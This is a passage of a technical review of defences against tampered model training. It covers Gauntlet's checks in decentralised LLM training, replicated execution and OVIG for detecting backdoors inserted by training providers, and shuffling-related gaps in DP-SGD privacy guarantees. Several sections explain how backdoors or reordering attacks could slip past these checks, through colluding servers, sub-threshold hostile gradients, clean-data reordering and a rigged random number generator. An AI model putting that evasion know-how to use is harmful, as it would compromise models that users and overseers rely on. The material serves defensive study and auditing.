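Open training projects can't rely on filters alone, because a participant might do no work at all and copy someone else's update. Gauntlet, a scheme that the company Templar AI built to pay participants for useful updates, tries to detect this by checking whether they used their assigned data. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works:

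1. In each round, every participant receives its own piece of the training data, trains on it and publishes an update.
2. A program called the validator picks a few participants and applies each one's update to a copy of the model.
3. It measures how much the update lowers the loss on the participant's assigned data, and how much it lowers the loss on other data chosen at random.
4. It records +1 if the assigned data improved more and −1 if they improved less, and keeps a running average of these results.

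A participant's score should average above zero over time if it trained on its assigned data, and around zero if it ignored that data. The validator multiplies this average by a rating of how useful the participant's updates are on random data. The product determines the payment and whose updates enter the model.

The check takes little compute because, for each participant, the validator computes only four losses on small amounts of data and no gradients. In the first run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, validators could compare five participants per round.

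Lidin and colleagues give no detection rate for this check. Their simulations tested whether the usefulness rating identifies participants who process more data or fall out of sync with the model. A single comparison is weak evidence, because someone who ignores the assignment passes about half the time. If honest participants passed 70% of the time, the validator would need about 60 comparisons to distinguish them from participants who ignore the assignment, with 5% false-positive and false-negative rates. With 25 participants and five checked per round, that would take about 300 rounds.

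A more basic gap is that participants can train on other data as well as the data they were assigned. Gauntlet allows this on purpose, since it rewards people for processing extra data. A dishonest participant can therefore add any genuine examples it likes to the assigned data and still pass the comparison. The update must still lower the loss on random text to be included, but a backdoor may hardly affect that loss, just as Shumailov and colleagues' backdoors hardly affected accuracy on clean images.

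Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that one bad update can enter before the sender's score falls. To limit the damage, they scale all updates to the same length before averaging them, so nobody can dominate the average by sending very large values. In the first run, the top 15 participants each had a fifteenth of the total weight. One person can register several times, although the payment formula makes one strong participant more profitable than many weak ones. An attacker willing to lose money could still try to fill several of the 15 places.

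The Covenant-72B run used Gauntlet on a much larger scale, with about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active at a time and 16.9 had their updates included. The system keeps spare participants ready to replace any that drop out, so the difference between these two figures is not the number of participants who cheated.

Participants in this run trained locally for 30 steps before sending one combined update. With batches of 192 sequences, each participant could choose the order of 5,760 sequences per round. The validator saw only the total change, and the published check does not test the order. The finished model scored about as well as centrally trained models of similar size on several benchmarks, so evidently no participant ruined the run, though this doesn't rule out a narrow backdoor.

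### Sending the same work to several providers

Clients who rent computing power often hand the whole training job to one provider, which could train on any data. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending parts of the job to other providers as well and comparing the results.

The client divides training into stretches of, for example, 2,000 steps, and the main provider runs all of them. For some stretches, the client also sends the same starting model and instructions to the other providers. It then measures how differently each pair of resulting models behaves on partly masked examples. Honest providers should return similar models, so the client looks for the tightest cluster of differences and tests whether the main provider belongs to it.

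In 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and mistook one honest server for a malicious one. However, the malicious servers each used a different backdoor and didn't cooperate. If at least half of the servers are malicious and return the same backdoored model, they can form a tight cluster of their own.

The amount of extra computation depends on how much work the client repeats. One of the experimental jobs had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating one stretch on 15 other servers adds a third to the total work and has a 1 in 45 chance of catching an attack confined to one stretch. The client would have to repeat 23 stretches for an even chance of catching it, which adds 7.7 times the original work with 16 servers, or 3.6 times with eight. The statistical test needs about six honest servers to be reliable,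 so the client can't reduce the extra work much further by using fewer servers.

Jia and colleagues argue that a real attacker would have to repeat the attack, because later clean training gradually removes a backdoor and the provider doesn't know which stretch of training will be the last. This helps the defender, but the provider could probably tell from a learning rate close to zero that training was about to end.

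There is little evidence on whether attacks that only choose or reorder clean examples can be detected. Jia and colleagues state in a footnote that an update from such an attack would still stand out from the updates produced by randomly drawn batches, but the attacks they tested all use altered data. Their honest servers also shuffled the data differently from one another, which makes honest results vary and a mild reordering harder to detect. A client who gave every provider the same data order would remove that source of variation.

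The method is also weak against subtle changes. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested a simplified version with seven servers, one of them malicious. The attacker added a hostile gradient to each update, small enough to keep the update within the normal spread, and still changed 64% of the predictions it targeted. The model had only narrowly got these predictions right, so they were easy to change.

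### Replaying random stretches

OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, removes the provider's freedom to choose data. Before training, the client publishes the starting model, the dataset, the data order, the seeds and the learning rates. The provider trains, saves the model at regular intervals, and publishes a hash that commits it to these saved copies. A public source of randomness selects some intervals only after the hash is published, and a committee replays them from the saved copies.

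The committee computes gradients at both the replayed and the claimed end of the interval, on the same batch, and compares them. It allows for rounding differences, but rejects the interval if the gradients differ by more than a limit that the client has calibrated in advance from honest runs on different chips. In the experiments, the limit was three times the largest differences seen in those runs.

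In the intervals that the committee replayed, OVIG detected every cheat tested, including skipping a tenth of a batch and using lower precision than agreed. When the committee checked single steps, changing one word fragment in a language model's input typically produced differences about 700 times the limit. Swapping one training example for another should therefore also be easy to detect.

Su and colleagues did not test reordering within an interval. At a low learning rate, reordering changes the parameters only slightly, so it would be harder to detect. An attacker could look for orders that stay under the limit, but their effect might be too small to matter. When the researchers adjusted a hostile gradient to the largest size that would pass, the attack's success rate on the language model fell from 86% to zero.

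OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals when the training set-up stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when the researchers reused a limit from a different dataset. For a run of a million steps with intervals of 2,000 steps, replaying 5% of the intervals on a five-member committee adds a calculated 14.3% to the computation, not counting the calibration. The client has to trust that most of the committee is honest, and the committee sees the training data.

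A careful cheat can still escape detection because the committee checks only a random 25 of the run's 500 intervals. An attack confined to one interval escapes 95% of the time, and an attacker has to cheat in 14 intervals before the chance of getting caught exceeds one half. Most of Shumailov and colleagues' clean-data backdoors needed only a few batches, which would fit easily into one interval. To protect the positions most useful to an attacker, a client could always replay the intervals where late data have the most weight, in addition to the random ones.

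To deter the rest, Su and colleagues require the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if any interval fails. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of failing an honest provider, they calculate a deposit of $493, which may be enough to stop a provider from skimping on computation. But by their formula, deterring a provider who expects to gain $1 million from a backdoor would require a deposit of about $21 million at the same rates.

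## Privacy guarantees that depend on how batches are sampled

The attacks described so far all need someone to interfere with the training data or its order. The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD, the standard method for training a model privately, can fail without any interference. This can happen because the guarantee usually assumes Poisson subsampling, while most DP-SGD programs shuffle the data instead.

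### One private training step

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one of them has a blank in place of one record. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

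The privacy guarantee limits how much including the record can change the probability of any result an outsider sees. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely, with $\varepsilon=1$ at most 2.7 times, and with $\varepsilon=3$ at most 20 times. The small number $\delta$, often $10^{-5}$ or less, allows for rare failures of this limit.

DP-SGD changes an ordinary training step as follows:

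1. It computes the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
4. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the model as usual.

In the toy set of the numbers 1 to 6, with a starting guess of 0, the batch {1, 5} has gradients −1 and −5. Clipping them to a maximum size of 2 gives −1 and −2, which sum to −3. If the noise is +0.8, the sum becomes −2.2, and dividing by the batch size of 2 gives −1.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the guess moves to 0.11, whereas without clipping and noise it would have moved to 0.3. No single number can change the clipped sum by more than 2, so noise of about that size hides whether a given number was in the batch.

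### Why secret batches help

DP-SGD can manage with less noise because each step uses only a small random batch, and an outsider doesn't know which records are in it. Suppose a training set has 60,000 records and the program includes each one in each batch with probability $q=1/600$, so that batches hold 100 records on average. Suppose also that including a certain record in a batch makes any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. If a result has probability $P_0$ without the record, its probability when the record is in the dataset is at most

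$$(1-q)\,P_0 + q\,e^{\varepsilon}P_0$$

The step therefore satisfies a stronger guarantee, $\varepsilon' = \ln\!\big(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)$. For $\varepsilon=1$ this is about 0.0029. Researchers call the improvement privacy amplification by subsampling.

An epoch has 600 such steps. Adding up their guarantees gives 1.72, but because the losses at different steps partly cancel, a standard theorem gives a lower total of 0.34 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. If an outsider knew the batches and the record was in one of them, the total would be 1. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD needs a more careful calculation, but the principle is the same.

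The term $(1-q)P_0$ assumes that a batch that misses the record has the same distribution as a batch from a dataset without it. This holds under Poisson subsampling, which includes each record independently, but not when every batch must have the same size, because each record that enters a batch then keeps another one out.

### What a fixed batch size reveals

With 60,000 records and an average batch size of 100, an epoch has 600 batches. Under Poisson subsampling, a given record has about a 37% chance of appearing in none of them, about a 37% chance of appearing once, and about a 26% chance of appearing more than once. Batch sizes vary, with a standard deviation of about 10. Under shuffling, the record appears exactly once per epoch and every batch has exactly 100 records.

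In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) constructed a simple case in which this regularity reveals whether a target record is present. Each record contributes a number between −1 and 1 to the sum of its batch, and an outsider sees the sums with noise added. The target record contributes +1, or 0 if it is a blank, and every other record contributes −1. Before noise is added, 599 of the 600 batches add up to −100. The remaining batch adds up to −98 if the target is present and −99 if it is a blank.

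The outsider therefore has to distinguish a batch that stands out by 2 from one that stands out by 1. Under Poisson subsampling, the worst case is harder for the outsider, who has to distinguish a batch that stands out by 1 from one that doesn't stand out at all. With 10,000 batches and $\sigma=0.5$, the largest noise value is typically about 1.9. Noise of that size hides an excess of 1 quite well, but an excess of 2 much less well.

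For this number of batches and this noise, at $\delta=10^{-6}$, Chua and colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ is below 1.96 under Poisson subsampling and above 10.994 under shuffling. When the batches are in a fixed order that the outsider knows, $\varepsilon$ is about 10.997, so shuffling provides almost no amplification here. With more noise, at $\sigma=1.3$, $\varepsilon$ is below 0.031 under Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

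Chua and colleagues proved that at very large values of $\varepsilon$, Poisson subsampling is less private than even a fixed order, because a record has a tiny chance of entering every batch. This matters mainly where the guarantee is already weak.

### Why trainers shuffle and report the Poisson figure

Poisson subsampling has to read records from anywhere in the dataset, which is slow when the data don't fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, which is awkward because JAX has to recompile parts of a program whenever its input size changes, and Google's TPU chips need fixed sizes. Shuffled batches avoid both problems, and ordinary training programs already produce them.

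Privacy loss is easier to calculate for Poisson subsampling because its steps are independent, and several free tools compute the total accurately. No exact method existed for shuffling. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD said that it shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many later projects did the same with less explanation. The Opacus library is an exception because it offers Poisson subsampling, and TensorFlow Privacy's reporting tool includes a reminder of the assumption. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), most implementations still shuffle the data but report the privacy figure for Poisson subsampling.

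Calculations by Chua and colleagues show that shuffling can be less private than Poisson subsampling. Reporting the Poisson guarantee for a model trained on shuffled batches can therefore overstate its privacy.

### Auditing shuffled training

Annamalai and colleagues, whose search of public code turned up programs that batch before they shuffle, also tested whether the gap appears in practice. They used a guessing game:

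1. An attacker picks a target record.
2. A challenger secretly flips a coin and trains a model either with the target or with a blank in its place.
3. The attacker examines the output and guesses which it was.

After many rounds, the attacker's mistakes give a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. If the attacker wrongly reports the target in a share $\alpha$ of the rounds with a blank, and misses it in a share $\beta$ of the rounds where it was present, then

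$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta-\delta}{\alpha}$$

For example, if an attacker recognises the target 32% of the time with 1% false alarms, $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 3.5. If $\varepsilon$ were 1, the attacker could recognise the target at most 2.7% of the time at the same false alarm rate. Annamalai and colleagues used the cautious end of the 95% confidence intervals for both error rates, so luck is unlikely to explain a violation.

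In every version of the game the attacker sees the model after each update and chooses the target's gradient. The versions differ in what else the attacker controls:

- The **natural** attacker controls nothing else.
- The **partially informed** attacker also sets the gradient of one other record in each batch, so that it points the opposite way from the target's. The batch that contains the target or its blank has no such record.
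- The **worst-case** attacker sets the gradient of every record in the dataset.

The table gives the lower limits for a small network trained on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing images. Each batch held 100 pictures, and the attacker played a million rounds.

| Claimed $\varepsilon$ | Natural | Partially informed | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
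| 1.0 | Below the claim | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| 2.0 | Below the claim | 4.66 | 5.18 |
| 4.0 | Below the claim | 5.78 | 6.43 |

With batches of 1,000, the partially informed attacker measured only 0.96 against a claim of 1.0. The audit can only give a lower limit, so this result doesn't prove that large batches are safe. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that the gradients of the ordinary pictures made the measurement less precise, and that about a billion rounds might reveal a larger gap.

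They also checked 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length from two papers on private image and language models, and found substantial gaps between the claimed and measured $\varepsilon$ in two-thirds of them. The largest gap was for a language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 3.00 claimed and 12.73 measured. An image classifier trained on photographs of places had 7.53 claimed and 13.54 measured. One setting for CIFAR-10 had hardly any gap, with 6.24 claimed and 6.39 measured. The measured values come from a simplified simulation with worst-case records, and nobody extracted private data from the published models.

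The measurements in the simulations matched the theoretical lower limits of Chua and colleagues, given enough rounds, and never exceeded them. This suggests that the limits are close to the true privacy loss under shuffling, although nobody had proved it.

### Faulty shuffles

Some programs shuffle less thoroughly than the theory of shuffling assumes. Annamalai and colleagues tested a program that shuffles only within blocks of 1,000 records and another that forms the batches first and then shuffles their order.

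| Claimed $\varepsilon$ | Full shuffle | Shuffled in blocks of 1,000 | Batched before shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.28–0.31 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.61–1.80 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

Block shuffling leaks more because a record can't move far. With 10,000 records and batches of 100, a target near the start of the file must be in one of the first ten batches, so the attacker can ignore the other 90. The partially informed attacker in this test did not know the block size but found it by trying several. The buffers in common data-loading libraries differ slightly from fixed blocks, and Chua and colleagues point out that these buffers still need a separate privacy analysis.

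When examples are batched before shuffling, the target is always in a batch with the same 99 others. If the gradients of those 99 all point one way and the gradients of all other examples point the opposite way, the target's batch is easy to find. Only the worst-case attacker can arrange this, and the two weaker ones would not notice any difference from a normal shuffle. But a file sorted by class or source might produce a milder version of this pattern without an attacker.

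### Whether a realistic attacker gains anything

The natural attacker is already powerful, since few outsiders can watch every update to a model and even fewer can also choose a record's gradient. Even so, the privacy loss from this attacker never exceeded the claimed $\varepsilon$.

The worst-case attacker has to control every gradient, which would make the model useless. The partially informed attacker looks more plausible, but the opposing gradient has to be missing from exactly the batch that contains the target. The auditors' program could arrange this because it knew where the target was, which is what an outsider would be trying to find out. If the opposing gradient were in every batch, the target's batch would stand out by 1 or not at all, as in the Poisson case. The 3.46 is therefore good evidence that the theory holds in a real network, but an outsider couldn't carry out the attack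 that produced it.

The attack seems to need almost complete control of the data. If an attacker instead added enough opposing records to make up half the dataset, the number of those records in a batch of 100 would typically vary by about five either way, which would largely hide a difference of 1 or 2.

Shuffling breaks the stated guarantee, but there is no evidence so far that a realistic attacker can exploit this. The broken guarantee still matters because differential privacy is meant to protect against attackers nobody has thought of yet, even if everyone else in the dataset colludes against one person. Someone who agreed to share medical records at $\varepsilon=3$ has not consented to $\varepsilon=12.73$. Keeping the intermediate models secret may help in practice, but it doesn't make the proof valid. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that, for non-convex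 losses in general, publishing only the final model gives no better guarantee under Poisson subsampling than publishing every update.

### Sampling schemes that match the guarantee

The easiest fix is to keep the shuffle and report the guarantee for a fixed order. Shuffling never makes privacy worse than a fixed order does, so this guarantee is always valid, but it is often very weak, as the 10.997 above shows. *Scalable DP-SGD* reports that the known guarantees specific to shuffling were often no better. A trainer who wants a strong guarantee without adding a lot of noise therefore has to change the sampling.

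**Truncated Poisson subsampling** keeps the random selection but gives every batch the same size. The trainer sets a maximum size, fills smaller batches with blanks that have no effect on the gradient, and drops random examples from batches that are too large. Chua and colleagues show how to prepare such batches for very large datasets by splitting the work across many machines. If the maximum is $B$ and training takes $T$ steps, truncation adds at most

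$$T\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\Pr[\text{batch size} > B]$$

to $\delta$. In the example with 60,000 records, making this negligible takes a maximum of about 185, so nearly half of each batch would be blanks. For batches of about 65,000, the same precaution adds only around 3%, because large random batches vary much less in proportion to their size.

Chua and colleagues trained models on 46 million records of online advertisements to predict which ones people would click. At the same noise level, truncated Poisson subsampling was about as accurate as shuffling. When they gave the shuffled runs at least the extra noise needed for a valid privacy guarantee, Poisson subsampling did better at low $\varepsilon$ and shuffling did slightly better at high $\varepsilon$. Without privacy noise, Poisson subsampling did worse, perhaps because one epoch leaves out about 37% of the examples, though fewer than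 1% remain unused after five epochs.

The method also works for language models. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model in Google's Gemma family whose data loader draws truncated Poisson batches during training. The model's privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon\le 2.0$ with $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Information that recurs in many sequences has weaker protection.

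**Balls-and-bins sampling** puts each example into exactly one batch per epoch, chosen at random and independently of the other examples. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, proposed it as a replacement for shuffling. Batch sizes vary, so knowing where the other examples are doesn't help an attacker locate the target. An outsider again has to tell an excess of 1 from no excess. The natural attacker in the audit is in the same position, which helps to explain why it never beat the Poisson figure.

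A program that already shuffles its data needs only to cut the shuffled list into batches of random sizes drawn from the right distribution. Chua and colleagues proved that this method is always at least as private as shuffling alone. In the settings they tested, it was about as private as Poisson subsampling or slightly more so, and its models were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling alone at the same noise level.

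At first trainers had to estimate the guarantee by simulation, which is slow when $\delta$ is very small. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, give a fast numerical method for a more general scheme that uses each example in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. When high accuracy is needed, the method is at least thousands of times faster than its predecessor, and in one case it also lowered the provable $\varepsilon$ from 0.985 to 0.92 with the same noise. They report that the scheme is slightly more private than Poisson subsampling in nearly all settings. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) adds explicit formulas that trainers can use to choose the noise level.

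The privacy guarantees of both Poisson subsampling and balls-and-bins sampling depend on the batch sizes staying secret. Batch sizes are easy to hide on one company's machines but hard to hide in federated learning, where the server can count the messages it receives. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) points out that the usual proofs no longer apply once someone knows the batch sizes. Capping the batch size (truncation) causes a related problem, because removing one person's record from a full batch lets another take its place, so the sum of gradients can change by two clipped gradients instead of one.

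To fix both problems, they add a random number of blank records to each batch before counting or truncating it. Given the published count, a missing person then looks like one more blank. In their tests, the best way of choosing the number of blanks raised $\varepsilon$ by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. In the example with 60,000 records, that would be about ten blanks per batch of 100.

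DP-SGD needs noise even when batches are sampled correctly. Ertan and van Dijk proved that one epoch of shuffled DP-SGD with $m$ batches needs $\sigma\ge 1/\sqrt{2\ln m}$ to prevent a worst-case attacker from doing much better than guessing. With 600 batches the threshold is 0.28, and below it such an attacker can get both error rates down to about 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar limit holds for Poisson subsampling, and they attribute it to how strong an attacker the privacy definition assumes. In their experiments, noise at this level lowered accuracy considerably.

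### When the noise is predictable

All these guarantees assume that outsiders can't predict the program's random numbers. Prabhu and colleagues therefore call for a cryptographically secure generator to choose the batches and add the noise. If an outsider can predict the batches but not the noise, the amplification disappears. In the earlier calculation, the $\varepsilon$ for an epoch would rise from 0.34 to 1 for a record used once, and to 2 for a record used twice.

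If the outsider can predict the noise, the updates they see are no longer private. In the toy step, someone who knew the noise was +0.8 could subtract it from −2.2 and recover the exact sum, −3. TensorFlow Federated had this kind of weakness because it used clock-based noise seeds, and neither Poisson subsampling nor balls-and-bins sampling would have helped. A trainer who publishes a seed so that others can check the data order also loses the amplification, and loses the whole guarantee if the noise comes from the same seed.

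## Checking and securing the shuffle inside a pipeline

The easiest defence against a hostile data order is to shuffle again, with a secret seed, at the last point the trainer controls, which is usually in the training process just before it passes a batch to the accelerator. If the new shuffle is uniform, covers the whole dataset and doesn't depend on how the data arrived, every final order is equally likely. The model will then train on the data in random order even if an attacker earlier in the pipeline sorted it by loss.

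The seed has to be secret because anyone who knows the shuffle can arrange the data in advance to cancel it. Suppose an attacker knows that the program will read a file of six numbers in the order of positions 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, and wants the model to train on the numbers 1 to 6 in ascending order. The attacker stores them as 2, 4, 6, 1, 5, 3. The file looks random and the shuffle runs as designed, but the output is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. A sampler with a known default seed, such as PyTorch's DistributedSampler, is vulnerable to this attack. A fixed file can cancel the shuffle of only one epoch, but that is the whole of a single-pass run.

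A late shuffle protects against a storage or network provider who changes the order in which data arrives, and against a supplier who groups similar examples into shards. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the sampler or the training code, because that person can skip the shuffle or rearrange the data afterward.

A full shuffle can't restore examples that a provider has dropped, although it does scatter repeated ones. Most of Shumailov and colleagues' backdoors needed three to five chosen batches, or at most 160 pictures at 32 per batch. A full shuffle would spread those pictures over more than 1,500 batches, or about one picture in every ten batches. That should greatly weaken an attack that tailors whole batches to the model's current parameters, though there seems to be no published test of this.

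With a very large dataset, the trainer may be able to reshuffle only a buffer of examples at a time. A buffer of several thousand examples would break up most of the pattern an attacker could create by rearranging 16 prefetched batches of 32, but it would do little against a provider who delivers all the easy examples in the first half of the run.

The program can shuffle identifiers instead of data. It draws a secret order of identifiers, requests each example by its identifier, and checks the example's hash against a stored one. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 50,000 pictures take up about 1.6 megabytes. Hashes for a billion text sequences would take up 32 gigabytes, which is still small compared with the text.

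### Recomputing the order

An exact audit can detect tampering in the sampler:

1. The training process logs the identifier of every example as it uses it.
2. An auditor runs the shuffle again from the recorded seed, on another machine.
3. The auditor compares the two lists.

In an honest run the lists are identical, so comparing them reveals even one swapped pair, and chance can't cause a false alarm. At four bytes per identifier, the log for 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 takes only 20 megabytes. The auditor can also compare the lists during training and stop the run at the first mismatch, before the model trains on the wrong batch.

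The auditor should use separately written code for the shuffle. Otherwise the audit would repeat any fault in the original, such as a forgotten set_epoch call, and report a perfect match.

Recomputing the order also requires the right software. According to PyTorch's documentation on randomness, a fixed seed gives the same series of numbers only if the program runs in the same environment and the programmer has removed all other sources of variation. NumPy's generators need their own seeds. If the shuffle shares a generator with other parts of the program, the order also depends on how many numbers those parts used first. A trainer can avoid this by giving the shuffle its own generator.

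Some mismatches will have harmless causes. A crash, a damaged file that the program skips, or a change in the number of machines can alter the order, so the log has to include these events too.

The audit's main weakness is that it relies on the log. A malicious sampler that writes its own log can record the expected order and supply a different one. The logging code should therefore run after the data loader and compute each identifier from the example itself, not copy it from the request. Random crops and rotations make the identifiers harder to check because they change the picture, so the auditor has to recompute the altered pictures too. This would also expose an attacker who replays old crops, as Shumailov and colleagues did in their reordering experiments.

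An attacker who controls the training code can falsify even this log. The auditor would then have to recompute some of the training steps from saved parameters.

### Testing the make-up of batches

An auditor who has the log but not the seed can still check whether the log looks like the result of a shuffle. With random reshuffling, every identifier should appear exactly once per epoch, which is easy to check by counting.

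The next test looks at what each batch contains. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a random batch of 128 should contain about 12.8 pictures of each. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual counts $O_i$ are from that:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{(O_i-12.8)^2}{12.8}$$

For random batches, this score follows the chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of classes, because the counts must add up to 128). The score averages 9 and exceeds 21.7 only 1% of the time. A batch with 128 pictures of a single class scores 1,152.

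An epoch has 390 full batches, so a threshold of 21.7 would flag about four correctly shuffled batches per epoch. Raising the threshold to about 37 lowers the chance of any false alarm in an epoch to about 1%.

Milder tampering is harder to detect. If one class has twice its normal share and the other nine split the rest equally, the batch scores only 14.2, and more than a tenth of untampered batches score higher. But the statistic grows with the amount of data, so if five batches in a row have this make-up, their combined counts score 71. An auditor should therefore test groups of neighbouring batches as well as single ones.

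The auditor also has to combine small batches, because Prabhu and colleagues give a minimum of five observations per category for the chi-square test. A CIFAR-10 batch of 32 averages only 3.2 pictures per class, so the test needs at least two batches at a time. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and batches of 128, it needs four.

The auditor has to choose categories that suit the likely attack. In the fairness experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, the attacker moved a surplus of low-earning women to the front of the epoch. An attacker could hide this from a test that counts only income or only sex by adding an equal surplus of high-earning men. Both totals would then be normal in every batch, and only a count of the four combinations of income and sex would reveal the attack. For language models, which have no classes, the auditor could count documents by source or language.

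The expected counts also have to match the pipeline, because a small shuffle buffer reading data stored by class fails the test even without an attacker. The fairest comparison is with simulated runs of the same pipeline under many random seeds.

### Testing the order of intact batches

The class test can't detect an attacker who only reorders finished random batches, because the contents of each batch stay the same. To detect this attack, the auditor needs to score each batch, for example by its average loss, and check whether the score depends on the batch's position.

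The scores must all come from one fixed checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Losses recorded during training fall as the model improves, so even shuffled batches would look sorted. A half-trained checkpoint is probably best, since a finished model has almost no loss on most of its training pictures. With a fixed checkpoint, the auditor needs to compute each example's loss only once and can then score the batches of any epoch by averaging the stored losses.

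The table shows what the auditor would find for 390 batches. The correlations use the ranks of the batch losses, and the sorted rows assume that the attacker ranked the batches the same way the auditor did.

| Sequence of batches | Correlation with position | Correlation with the next batch | Spread of batch losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.05 | Normal |
| Low to high | 1 | 0.99 | Normal |
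| High to low | −1 | 0.99 | Normal |
| Oscillating inward or outward | −0.004 | −0.996 | Normal |
| Two high, two low, repeated | About 0 | About 0 | Normal |
| Regrouped by loss, then in random order | 0 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.05 | About 11 times normal |

The correlation between loss and position clearly reveals a plain sort. An attacker can defeat that test by alternating high and low losses, as the two oscillating orders do, but then the correlation between the losses of successive batches is close to −1.

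An attacker can also evade that test by alternating two high batches with two low ones, which keeps both correlations close to zero. Comparing each batch with the one two places later would reveal this pattern, but the attacker could then repeat a longer one, such as three high, one low, one high, three low, which keeps that correlation close to zero as well. The auditor can keep adding tests, but an attacker who knows them can look for an order that passes them all. Recomputing the order from the seed avoids this problem.

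In practice the attacker ranks the batches with a surrogate model, so a sorted order won't give a correlation of exactly 1. If the surrogate's and the checkpoint's losses have a correlation of 0.5 on individual pictures, their averages over random batches have the same correlation. The auditor would then find a correlation of about 0.5, which is still ten times the chance variation.

An attacker could also sort the data only slightly. A correlation of 0.1 in one epoch does not prove sorting, because it is only two standard deviations from zero. But the average over 100 epochs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.005 by chance, so an average of 0.1 would be clear evidence of sorting.

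These sequence tests are probably less important than the tests of batch contents, because reordering fresh batches lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point in the published experiments.

### A rigged random number generator

Auditors can also test the numbers a generator produces, but Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* how an attack on a generator can get past such tests. Their attack targeted randomised smoothing rather than the order of batches. Randomised smoothing is a method of certifying that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer.

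Randomised smoothing adds fresh bell-curve noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the method certifies that no change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$, a split of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.58. An attacker who distorts the noise so that the leading answer wins more often therefore makes the classifier look safer than it is.

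The researchers modified PCG64, NumPy's default generator, which produces 64-bit numbers. NumPy turns each number into a noise value, using eight bits to pick a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign, and the other 55 for the position within the slice. One version of the attack made every negative value positive, which inflated the certified radius by up to 81 times. A subtler version made one in five negative values positive. It inflated the radius by up to 18 times, but for about nine pictures in ten the radius grew by less than 50% or shrank.

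The attack with the 81-fold effect was easier to detect than a subtler version. The researchers ran a set of 15 tests published by NIST on 1,000 streams of a million bits each. A good generator should pass each test on at least 980 of the streams. The 81-fold version never passed the frequency test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, while the subtler version passed it on 299 streams. Three of the tests detected every version of the attack at this length. They missed the subtler version only on streams shorter than about 100,000 bits, but NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is just 100 bits.

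The bias is easier to detect in a longer stream. Changing one negative sign in five lowers the share of ones from 50% to 49.84%. In a stream of a million bits, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points, so this gap of 0.16 points is about three standard deviations. Such a stream should fail the test about 70% of the time, as it did. In a stream of 100 bits, the gap is far too small to notice.

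Testing the finished noise helps but is not conclusive. On 5,000 values, noise from the subtle sign attack clearly failed a standard normality test. Noise from another attack, which moved every fifth value closer to zero and inflated the radius by up to six times, passed the same test. In larger samples, even noise from the unmodified generator failed one of the six noise tests.

The Mersenne Twister, which PyTorch uses on CPUs, failed almost all the NIST tests in these experiments, although it normally does well on them. It may have failed because the test program padded the generator's 32-bit outputs with zeros to fill 64 bits.

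Passing the tests doesn't make a generator secure either. NumPy's PCG64 passed them all but isn't cryptographically secure. Prabhu and colleagues ran DeltaSiege, a program that looks for violations of differential privacy, on the noise from the Opacus library. It reported about as many violations with a cryptographically secure generator as with an ordinary one, so its results didn't show whether an outsider could predict the noise.

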